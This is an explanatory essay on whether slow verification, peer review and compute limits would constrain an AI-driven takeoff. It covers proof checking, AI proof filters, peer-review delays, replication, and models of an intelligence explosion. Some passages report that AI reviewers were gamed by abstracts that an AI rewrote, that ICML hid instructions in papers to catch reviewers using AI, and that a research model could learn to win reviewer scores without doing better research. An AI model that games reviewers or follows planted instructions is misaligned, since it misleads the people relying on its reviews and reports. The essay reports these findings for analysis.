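Some mathematical results need no expert reader at all. In the degree–diameter problem, the aim is to build the largest possible network in which every point has at most *d* connections and nobody needs more than *k* steps to get from any point to any other. Starting from one point, you can reach at most *d* points in one step, *d*(*d* − 1) more in the second, and so on. The network therefore has at most

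1 + *d* + *d*(*d* − 1) + … + *d*(*d* − 1)^(*k*−1)

points. For three connections and two steps this is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, and a network with ten points exists. For most larger values nobody knows the true maximum, so mathematicians keep a table of the largest networks found so far.

To check a new record, a computer counts the points and connections, then measures the distance between every pair of points. For a network with 10,000 points and ten connections each, this takes about a billion simple operations, or a few seconds. The statement is so simple that it is very hard to misread.

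DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in this table from the start of 2026 to 7 October, affecting 80 of its 126 entries. Each affected entry was replaced 2.4 times on average, so many of the new records lasted only months. The timing fits the arrival of better AI, but DeBardeleben cautions that the historical log is incomplete and that the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Increased interest from people using ordinary search programs could also have contributed.

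The check confirms only that a network beats the old record. Proving that no larger network exists is much harder, and for most records no one has done it.

### Who reads the proofs?

DeBardeleben expects that for results that are harder to state, the bottleneck will become formalising them, reviewing them independently, correcting them and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics. This work involves a lot of sorting. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages.

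This is mostly a problem of how many results experts can check at once. If the 42% applies to families, about 216 have no Lean proof. Suppose an expert needs two weeks to check each one. One expert would need more than eight years to check them all, while 216 experts working in parallel could finish in two weeks. But only a handful of people may be qualified to check a given result, and they have their own work to do. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would at least have shown readers where to start.

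*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI to decide which proofs experts should read. Its method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that one suspected error is easier to judge than a whole proof. One program splits the proof into halves and quarters and looks for errors in the whole and in every piece. Another judges several times whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of those judgments find the same error serious, and experts read the proofs that remain.

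A filter like this shouldn't throw away many correct proofs, because these may be rare. So Nie and colleagues first limit the share of valid proofs it may reject, then try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible. If a fraction *p* of all proofs are valid, and the filter rejects a fraction *a* of the valid ones and *b* of the invalid ones, experts must read

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *a*))

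proofs for each valid one they find. On research-level problems, with *a* limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid proofs. Simply asking the same model to vote on each whole proof 16 times rejected 36%.

| Share of proofs that are valid | No filter | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 68 | 45 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The table shows how many proofs must be read to find one valid proof. OSVerify helps a lot when valid proofs are rare, but if Sutherland is right that most of OpenAI's manuscripts are correct or fixable, it would save little reading there. The real saving may also be smaller than the table shows, because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they measured the results on. But stronger models could save more, since the researchers deliberately used weak ones, and further training raised the 58% to 62%.

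OSVerify may be more useful for finding errors to fix. Nie and colleagues ran it with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another paper, on a number-theory conjecture open for over 50 years, it caught a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. Treating repeated AI reviews as independent checks is therefore risky, since they can all miss the same mistake.

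### Will AI take over formalisation too?

If an AI can write Lean proofs as fast as it finds new theorems, most of this backlog should disappear. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) said that proofs for ten research-level problems were hard to verify without expert review. Seven months later, the company's models formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Hales's team had needed eleven years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, over 5,000 times as long. The two proofs are too different for this to be a fair measure of progress, but formalisation is clearly getting faster.

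The job isn't finished for the other 58% of OpenAI's main results. Nie and colleagues still describe formalising research proofs as costly. One likely reason is that an advanced theorem may depend on decades of earlier work that nobody has written in Lean, and someone must formalise that work or take it on trust. Formalising it takes a lot of work, but that work is done on a computer, and everyone can reuse a theorem once someone has formalised it.

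AI could also help check the statements. Two AI systems could separately translate the same theorem into Lean, and Lean could then check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. They could also test a definition on examples with known answers, which would quickly expose a mistake like the one with 2 − 3. But both systems might misunderstand the problem in the same way, and neither precaution would have helped with Navier–Stokes, where the loophole was in the official wording.

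Where no formal proof is available, an AI that builds on its own results needs an increasingly accurate checker. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI that generates candidate results, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 candidates are new and valid, 500 are invalid, and the rest repeat earlier results. A checker that accepts 90% of valid results and 1% of invalid ones lets through 90 new truths and 5 errors. Once the easy discoveries have run out, perhaps only one candidate in 1,000 is new and valid. If there are still 500 invalid ones, the same checker lets through about 5 errors for every new truth. In general, errors outnumber new truths when

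share invalid × chance of accepting an invalid result > share new and valid × chance of accepting a valid one

If the theorems are stated correctly, a sound proof checker avoids this problem because it almost never accepts an invalid proof.

Human readers would still matter for human mathematics. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that mathematicians must still judge a result's assumptions and significance, and want explanations they can build on. DeBardeleben raises the objection that capable AI should make choosing and checking easier too, since both involve reasoning. He answers that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority of an institution. That is a good answer for most of science, but pure mathematics needs no measurements, and an AI can use a theorem without an institution's approval.

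In mathematics, slow testing looks like a weak limit on a takeoff. An AI could find, formalise and use a theorem within days, while human experts took months to catch up. How much this would speed up its self-improvement depends on how much of that improvement it can prove in advance. It might prove that a new algorithm always gives the right answer, but it would normally have to train a model to learn whether a new training method makes models more capable.

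## Peer review and replication: how results come to be accepted

The proof checker Lean can verify a proof before any mathematician has read it. Most scientific results have no such checker, and a result can be correct before anyone has shown that it is, or shown to be correct before other scientists accept it. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. He was right, but geologists only got strong evidence around the 1960s, much of it from the sea floor, and most of them accepted the idea soon afterwards. Fresnel had good evidence for his wave theory of light more than a decade before his last opponents gave in. Scientists can also accept a result too early. Psychology journals have published many findings that failed when researchers tested them again.

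Scientists mostly rely on peer review to decide which results to accept. Replication, which means repeating the study, is a stronger check but happens much less often.

### What reviewers check

An author sends a manuscript to a journal, whose editor either rejects it straight away (a "desk rejection") or sends it to two or more experts in the field. These reviewers judge whether the methods can support the conclusions, whether the statistics make sense, and whether the result is new and important enough for the journal. The editor then accepts the manuscript, rejects it or asks for changes. A revised manuscript can go through another round of review.

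Reviewers hardly ever repeat the experiment, and they usually don't rerun the analysis either. They trust that the authors did what they describe. They also miss errors that would be easy to check for. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a search of 2.5 million papers that found 2,810 that cited at least one nonexistent work. That is only about one paper in 900, but a reviewer could have caught any of these by looking up the reference. Journals had corrected or retracted 1.6% of these 2,810 papers, but never because of the references.

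The benefit of peer review is hard to demonstrate. *Improving the quality of publications in and advancing the paradigms*, a statement about pharmacy research, says that systematic reviews could not demonstrate its added value, but that no alternative is more reliable. Peer review may still help in ways that are difficult to measure, such as by making authors more careful because they expect experts to read their work.

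### Seventeen weeks for six hours' work

Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a peer review time of 17 weeks, even though each reviewer spends only about six hours on a manuscript in each round. The 17 weeks comes from Huisman and Smits (2017). Their paper, *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, analysed 3,500 reports that authors had submitted to a website about their experiences with journals. These authors weren't a representative sample, but conservation biologists gave a similar figure in *How Long Is Too Long in Contemporary Peer Review?* They reported that a first decision typically took 14.4 weeks, and thought about six weeks would be ideal.

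The six-hour figure comes from *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021), which took it from a 2009 survey of 3,597 reviewers. Two other surveys it mentions gave 5 and 8.5 hours, and *The political economy of academic publishing* gives 7.35 hours for scientists in Austria. All of these are reviewers' own estimates, and Aczel and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much they work.

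Six hours is about 0.2% of 17 weeks, or just under 1% if we count only 40 working hours a week. Reviewers can read the same manuscript at the same time, so a second reviewer needn't add to the wait. For most of the 17 weeks, nobody is reviewing the manuscript. Huisman and Smits write that papers often lie untouched on reviewers' desks and in editorial offices, and that a third of journals take more than two weeks to send a desk rejection.

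Editors also have to find willing reviewers. *A retrospective analysis of submissions, acceptance rate, open peer review operations* reports that the journal *Head & Face Medicine* invited 431 experts to review 82 manuscripts, and 174 agreed. One manuscript needed 18 invitations. Accepted papers took about 96 days, of which reviewers' first reports took about 40. The other 56 were spent on revision and further review. Some of that time was probably work rather than waiting, since reviewers can ask for another analysis or even another experiment.

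Paying reviewers seems to speed up peer review. Huisman and Smits cite a study in which the median time to a first response fell from 90 days to 70 when reviewers were paid. The share of responses that took more than six months fell from 16% to 1%. The reports also got longer, so reviewers don't seem to have rushed them.

An AI assistant that cut a reviewer's work from six hours to one would save only five hours out of 17 weeks, unless the reviewer also started sooner. Replacing the reviewer with an AI could remove most of the wait, because the AI could start immediately.

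Hebenstreit and colleagues also give an average of 199 days from preprint to publication, from L. Manganaro's 2024 study of biomedical papers. (A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online before a journal has accepted it.) This is longer than 17 weeks partly because a paper is often submitted to more than one journal. Aczel and colleagues assume an average of one rejection for every published article.

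But anyone can read a preprint and build on it during those 199 days. If scientists had to make ten discoveries in a row, and nobody could start on the next one until the previous one had passed a 17-week review, the reviews alone would take more than three years. In fields where people share preprints, the next team can start right away, at the risk of building on a mistake.

### More manuscripts to review

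Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. The committee overseeing the reviews tripled to 28,000 people, so the number of submissions per member fell by about a third. Recruiting can keep up with submissions as long as there are enough qualified people, but these figures don't measure whether the new members reviewed as well as the old ones.

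Language models probably account for some of the growth in manuscripts. In a *Science* study of over two million preprints, authors who used language models posted 36 to 60% more manuscripts, according to the neuroscientist Tim Requarth in the magazine *Persuasion*. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* gives a range of 23.7 to 89.3% across fields for the same study. Some of these authors might have become more productive anyway. Language models probably processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, according to Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026). If the researchers who used them wrote 50% more papers than they otherwise would have, they raised the number of biomedical papers by only about 5%. But the share of authors using AI has grown since then.

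Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). The journal's editors ran 6,957 submissions through a program that detects AI writing. Manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in a journal. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that by January 2026 the average readability of submissions was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier.

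If a journal already working at full capacity received 42% more manuscripts and tried to review them all, it would end the first year with a backlog of about five months' work, and the backlog would keep growing. Editors at *Organization Science* avoid some of this backlog by rejecting many manuscripts at the initial screening. This saves reviewers' time, but editors who have to make more decisions quickly will probably also reject more good papers.

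Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued in a July 2026 editorial that AI has made scientific publishing slower and more expensive. *هوش مصنوعی انتشار مقالات را «کندتر، بدتر و گرانتر» کرده است*, an account of the editorial by the Iranian news agency ILNA, reports his reasoning that authors submit more papers, the papers contain more errors, and journals need more people to check them. He accepts that AI tools can help find fake references, manipulated images and plagiarism. He expects the models to improve, but not to stop making such errors altogether, because they produce likely sequences of words instead of reasoning their way to the truth.

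Thorp is in a good position to know what checking requires at his own journals, but his prediction about future models is less convincing. A model that predicts words may well invent a reference, but a journal can look up every reference with a simple program, so it needn't add staff for that job as the number of papers grows. He had been more hopeful in January, when he wrote that AI would let scientists do more if they chose the right uses for it (BioWorld, *Top and slop*, 2026).

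### How good are AI reviewers?

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Thorp. They run a service that pays academics to review drafts before submission. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes how they had Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 of these human reviews, which covered 124 papers. A different company's model, GPT-5.5, then judged which review in each pair was better and preferred the AI's every time. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half.

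These results are impressive, especially since the human reviewers were well paid, but they are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 judgments out of 30, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 95%. GPT-5.5 may also be biased toward the writing of other language models. The judges assessed how good the reviews looked by the service's criteria, not how many real errors each review found. A better test would insert known errors into papers and see which reviewers catch them. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the study interesting but thinks it doesn't support its headline claims. He also gave the study to Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, whose assessment largely matched his.

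AI reviewers are also easy to fool. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested what happens when an AI rewrites a paper's abstract to get a better review from an AI reviewer, without changing the science. The best version of the attack worked about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the reviewer had originally recommended rejection. On a 10-point scale, it raised the average score by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The attacker didn't need to know which model was reviewing. For a ten-page paper, the attack took about five minutes and cost a dollar.

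Both reviewers were small, cheap models, and stronger ones might be harder to fool. A journal could also hide the abstract from the AI, but authors might then rewrite the rest of the paper. ThePrint reports that other researchers call such rewriting "paper laundering" and worry that all scientific writing will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward.

A company that uses AI to review its own research could create the same problem by accident, even without dishonest authors. If it trained a research model to get high scores from a reviewing model, the research model might learn to write persuasive abstracts instead of doing better research. To prevent this, the company would need to check some results in another way.

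Many human reviewers already use AI, often against the rules. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning caught some of them. Authors who submit a paper there have to review other people's papers, and the conference bans AI for this. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that told any AI to include certain phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of authors this way and rejected their papers. The share who used AI is probably higher, since anyone who noticed the phrases could have deleted them. AI probably wrote 21% of the reviews at another AI conference in 2025.

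TecnoAndroid reports that two Italian researchers received two identical reviews of the same paper, presumably because both reviewers had used the same AI. Editors ask for two reviews because one reviewer may notice what the other missed, but identical reviews don't provide that benefit.

Some journals still don't allow reviewers to use AI at all. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defends such a ban at two medical journals, partly on the grounds that a reviewer who uploads a manuscript shares unpublished work with an AI company. This is a reasonable worry for journals, but it wouldn't slow down an AI company reviewing its own results.

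### How often results hold up when somebody repeats them

A paper can pass peer review and still be wrong, and replication projects give some idea of how often this happens. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. Nearly all the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. In 2018 another team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 replicated. In a cancer biology project reported in 2021, 46% of the effects tested replicated by most of the project's criteria, and the typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original paper.

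A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was wrong. The second team may have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on a detail that neither team noticed. But these replication rates are too low for anyone to trust a finding in these fields just because a journal published it.

The cancer project also shows how slow replication can be. It started in 2013 with plans to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. Some of the delay came from the biology, but a lot came from missing information. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough in the original paper for the team to repeat it without asking the authors, and many authors were little help. Better records would have removed much of this delay.

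An AI might not need to replicate every finding. In four replication projects covering 103 findings, researchers bet beforehand on which findings would hold up, and the betting favored the right outcome 73% of the time. Always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. So people can partly predict the result of a replication by reading the paper and knowing the field. A better reasoner could perhaps predict more accurately and save its experiments for the doubtful cases. As with AlphaFold, it would still need some real results to check its predictions against.

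### An AI audit of two economists

Rerunning an analysis on the original data is often much quicker than repeating an experiment, and AI agents can now do some of this work, but authors have to share their data. Infobae's *Experto analiza cómo la IA permitirá a los científicos "hacer más"* (2026) reports that authors shared their data for 69% of 2,680 papers that *Science* published between 2021 and 2024.

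In late October 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen drew attention to an anonymous audit of research by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, Berkeley economists known for their work on inequality. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes how the auditor had one agent based on Claude and another based on ChatGPT try to replicate Saez and Zucman's analyses, and a third agent check the results. The auditor claimed to have found a number of problems but didn't publish the data or code.

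Zucman called the audit a hit job and replied that his and Saez's data and code were public and that other researchers had scrutinised them for years. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is hopeful because he thinks published research has become far easier to check. But he also thinks that people who replicate research must make their own work replicable, and that the auditor's failure to do so is reason enough to ignore this audit. That seems right, because two agents and a checker could all have misread the same variable, and nobody else can tell whether they did.

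Kelkar, who also works at Berkeley, is more pessimistic. He thinks easy replication will help when people cooperate, but that opponents will use it to keep producing papers and counter-papers without end. The Saez–Zucman dispute supports his view so far. An AI can check in minutes whether a program reproduces a table, but much of the argument about inequality is over choices such as how to divide up income that never appears on a tax return. Faster computation doesn't settle which choice is best, and it may give each side more results to argue about.

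### When programmers produced twice as much

Software companies also rely on review. A programmer proposes a change, and a colleague usually reads it before merging it into the product. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The merge rate (the share of proposed changes that were merged) stayed flat, as did the revert rate (the share later undone).

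Reviewers therefore approved about twice as many changes without an increase in the share later reverted. This is good evidence that review does not always become a bottleneck as soon as people produce more. It is weaker evidence that the reviews were as good as before. The merge rate could also have stayed flat because reviewers stopped reading carefully, and the revert rate only counts problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. A security flaw, for example, can stay hidden for years. Even with a flat revert rate, the number of bad changes roughly doubled.

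Programmers can also run automatic tests in minutes and easily undo a change, which most scientists can't do. A journal that accepts twice as many papers has no comparable way to find out which ones were wrong. A doubling is also small compared with the increases people expect during a takeoff.

### Does anyone outside have to agree?

A company that uses its results only to improve its own AI doesn't need anyone outside to accept them. Skipping outside review means missing some errors, but it can still save time overall. Suppose review takes 17 weeks and catches a serious mistake in one result out of twenty. A company that waits for each review before moving on then waits 340 weeks, or about six and a half years, for every mistake caught. Unless a typical mistake would set it back longer than that, it will move faster by not waiting. If an AI reviewer took one day and caught half as many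 mistakes, the company would wait only 40 days for each one, which would often be worth it. So a company in a hurry would probably skip journal review but still check its work.

In this example, one result in forty would still contain a mistake that outside reviewers would have found. If the company built forty results on top of one another, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one such mistake. Some mistakes would show up quickly because the next thing the company built wouldn't work. Others, such as an error in a test of whether a model is safe to release, might stay hidden until they had caused harm that can't be measured in weeks of lost work.

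## AI research: experiments that run on computers

A company that only wants to improve its own AI runs its experiments on computers, so it doesn't need patients, cell cultures or a particle collider. It can also skip journal review. The claim that slow tests rule out a fast takeoff is therefore hardest to defend for AI research.

AI research is also the case that matters most. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would find better algorithms, which would make the systems better at finding more, and progress would keep speeding up on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips. This would not require curing a disease or building a fusion reactor, so slow tests could prevent it only if they were tests of AI.

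### Fifty minutes or two months

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts text one fragment, or token, at a time, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. To test a new method, a researcher trains one model with it and one without it, using the same computing power for each, and measures which model predicts unseen text better or solves more test problems.

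By a common rule of thumb, training takes about

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

arithmetic operations. A small model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in 50 minutes. For a very large model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 such chips would take 58 days. In the same time they could run about 170 million of the small experiments.

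How long an AI experiment takes depends mostly on its size, and the number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If that is right, cancelling every final run would have let the company do only about 11% more experiments.

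### When a small experiment picks the wrong method

Researchers would rarely need two-month experiments if small ones reliably predicted the results of large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the encouraging example of OpenAI, which predicted certain properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI was predicting how well one method would work at a larger scale. Researchers comparing two methods need to know which will work better, and the ranking can change with scale.

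Suppose method A has an error rate of 10% in a small experiment, and the rate falls by 21% each time computing power increases tenfold. Method B starts at 12% but falls by 24% each time. With a thousand times more computing power, A is still slightly better, with an error rate of 4.9% compared with 5.3% for B. With a million times more, B is slightly better, at 2.3% compared with 2.4% for A. A careful researcher who tried both methods at several small sizes could notice that B improves faster and predict that it would overtake A, provided the measurements weren't too noisy. Better reasoning could therefore let researchers learn more from small experiments.

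Some evidence suggests that scale matters a lot in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that better algorithms made the main phase of training about 1.5 times more efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times for the largest ones. Over five years, those gains compound to about 8 times for small models and 98 times for the largest, so small experiments would have missed much of the benefit. In the extreme case Cunningham and colleagues consider, improving the algorithms eventually achieves nothing until the company gets more chips.

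### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs, research computing power *K* and research labour *L*, which can come from people or AI. Together they produce research effort *F*:

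*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other fairly easily. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits how much the other can contribute.

The effect of extra labour depends heavily on σ. When γ is one half, computing power is fixed at 1 and σ = 2, the formula becomes *F* = (½ + ½√*L*)², so a hundred times more labour gives about 30 times more research effort. With σ = 0.5, it becomes *F* = 1/(½ + ½/*L*), which is Amdahl's law with half the work fixed, and the same increase in labour doesn't quite double the effort.

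| Research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 5.3 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 | 2 |

Both high and low values of σ are plausible. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, spot bugs before running them and learn more from each result, which suggests that labour can replace computing power. But researchers still have to run experiments to find out whether their ideas work, and ten thousand of them sharing one small cluster of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

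Whitfill and Wu then describe how fast algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* rises with *A*.

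If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. They find a φ above 1 implausible because even a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

In this formula, an explosion means growth that speeds up without limit, but a takeoff can be fast without one. With σ = 0.8, research effort has a ceiling, but ten thousand times more labour still gives 11 times more research effort. If progress sped up by the same factor, a decade of progress would take about eleven months. A σ slightly below 1 is therefore much weaker evidence for a slow takeoff than a σ near zero.

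### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a company minimises its costs, the formula implies

ln(computing power per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

When wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much computing power per researcher, while one with σ = 0.5 will use only about 1.4 times as much. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024.

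The first version of the analysis estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 2.58, so labour and computing power seemed to replace each other easily. The estimate was high because chips had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had bought far more of them per researcher.

The second version measured how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, instead of its total computing power. Models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

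The two versions differ in what they count as an experiment. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. A company can now run twice as many experiments on models that good, which is one of Forethought's reasons for thinking that fixed hardware won't stop progress. But if the company uses the saved compute to train a better model, and its next experiments have to be run at nearly that scale, it can't run any more of them than before. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough about new models from experiments on older, smaller ones.

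The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe how much computing power went to research. They assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year would make it nine times as much, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio wouldn't change σ if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the years.

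The same assumption makes the second version look better than it is. That version accounts for 98% of the variation in computing power per researcher, but the computing power being explained is a third of the training computing power used to explain it, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

The first result is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1 to below it, though not by a statistically clear margin. They acknowledge many of the weaknesses, including the small sample and wages estimated partly from job postings.

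A more recent analysis, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines when AI labour can replace human labour but deliberately leaves out limits on experiments and training runs, so it can't show which of the two versions is right.

### The case for an explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen once AI could do every job in AI research. The chips used to train such a system could run enough copies of it to do the work of perhaps millions of top researchers. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that the doubling time could shorten to a month or two.

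Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1, all doublings take equally long. With *r* above 1, each is quicker than the last, because the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. With *r* below 1, progress gradually slows.

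Forethought mostly relies on past estimates of *r* from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.6 for a measure of how efficiently AI learns from data by trial and error. Forethought raised its own estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities.

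Past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, so Forethought lowered its range for *r* to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. If the first doubling takes a month, *r* = 0.5 makes software about 13 times better in a year, with each doubling taking twice as long as the last. With *r* = 2, the formula reaches infinity after about three and a half months. Physical limits would stop progress before then, but the range is still wide enough to include both a steady slowdown and a rapid acceleration.

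The reduction for fixed hardware may also be too small. If σ is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion amounts to multiplying *r* by labour's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Multiplying Forethought's range of 1 to 4 by a third gives about 0.3 to 1.3, which makes an explosion look considerably less likely. If σ is above 1, multiplying by a third reduces *r* too much.

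Forethought also considers the time needed to train each new system. If every generation needed a two-month training run before work on the next could begin, there could be at most six generations a year. Forethought suggests that companies could shorten these runs. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could train a system with ten times more effective computing power in a third of the time. If this happened with every generation, the runs would last 60 days, 20 days, about a week and so on, for a total of less than 90 days.

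But a 30-fold gain is nearly five doublings, which would take about two and a half years at today's rate and five months even at one doubling a month. The training runs would therefore shrink this quickly only if progress had already sped up enormously. AI could also improve in ways that don't require long runs, such as better tools and instructions for existing models, though it is unclear how much these can help.

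None of these formulas includes a minimum duration for an experiment, so when σ is above 1, they imply that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. In reality, researchers would have to wait for some results before deciding what to try next. A chain of fifty experiments would take about two days if each lasted an hour, but fifty weeks if each lasted a week. Neither Forethought nor Whitfill and Wu estimate how long these chains are, although the slow-takeoff argument depends most on that number.

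### What AI companies reported in 2026

The best evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from AI companies, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a task that the company gives each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

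This is impressive, but testing is easiest in this kind of research. A computer can run the program, time it, and check whether the output is still right. The starting code also had a lot of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code on a company's chips is already 50% efficient, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

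Anthropic also had its agents work on a more open-ended problem, whether a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. However, the result from these small experiments didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

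Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because the sample included only moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't mean that Claude generally has better judgment. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, though it could see how each session had turned out.

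OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI had much more computing power than before, which DeBardeleben notes may explain part of the increase. He also warns that running more experiments doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

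The agents still needed a lot of help. Someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' work. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other delays, which is what we would expect if σ is below 1.

### Is the feedback strong enough to keep speeding up?

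Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, tried to work out whether AI's contribution to AI research is already enough to make progress accelerate by itself. In their analysis, this happens if

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

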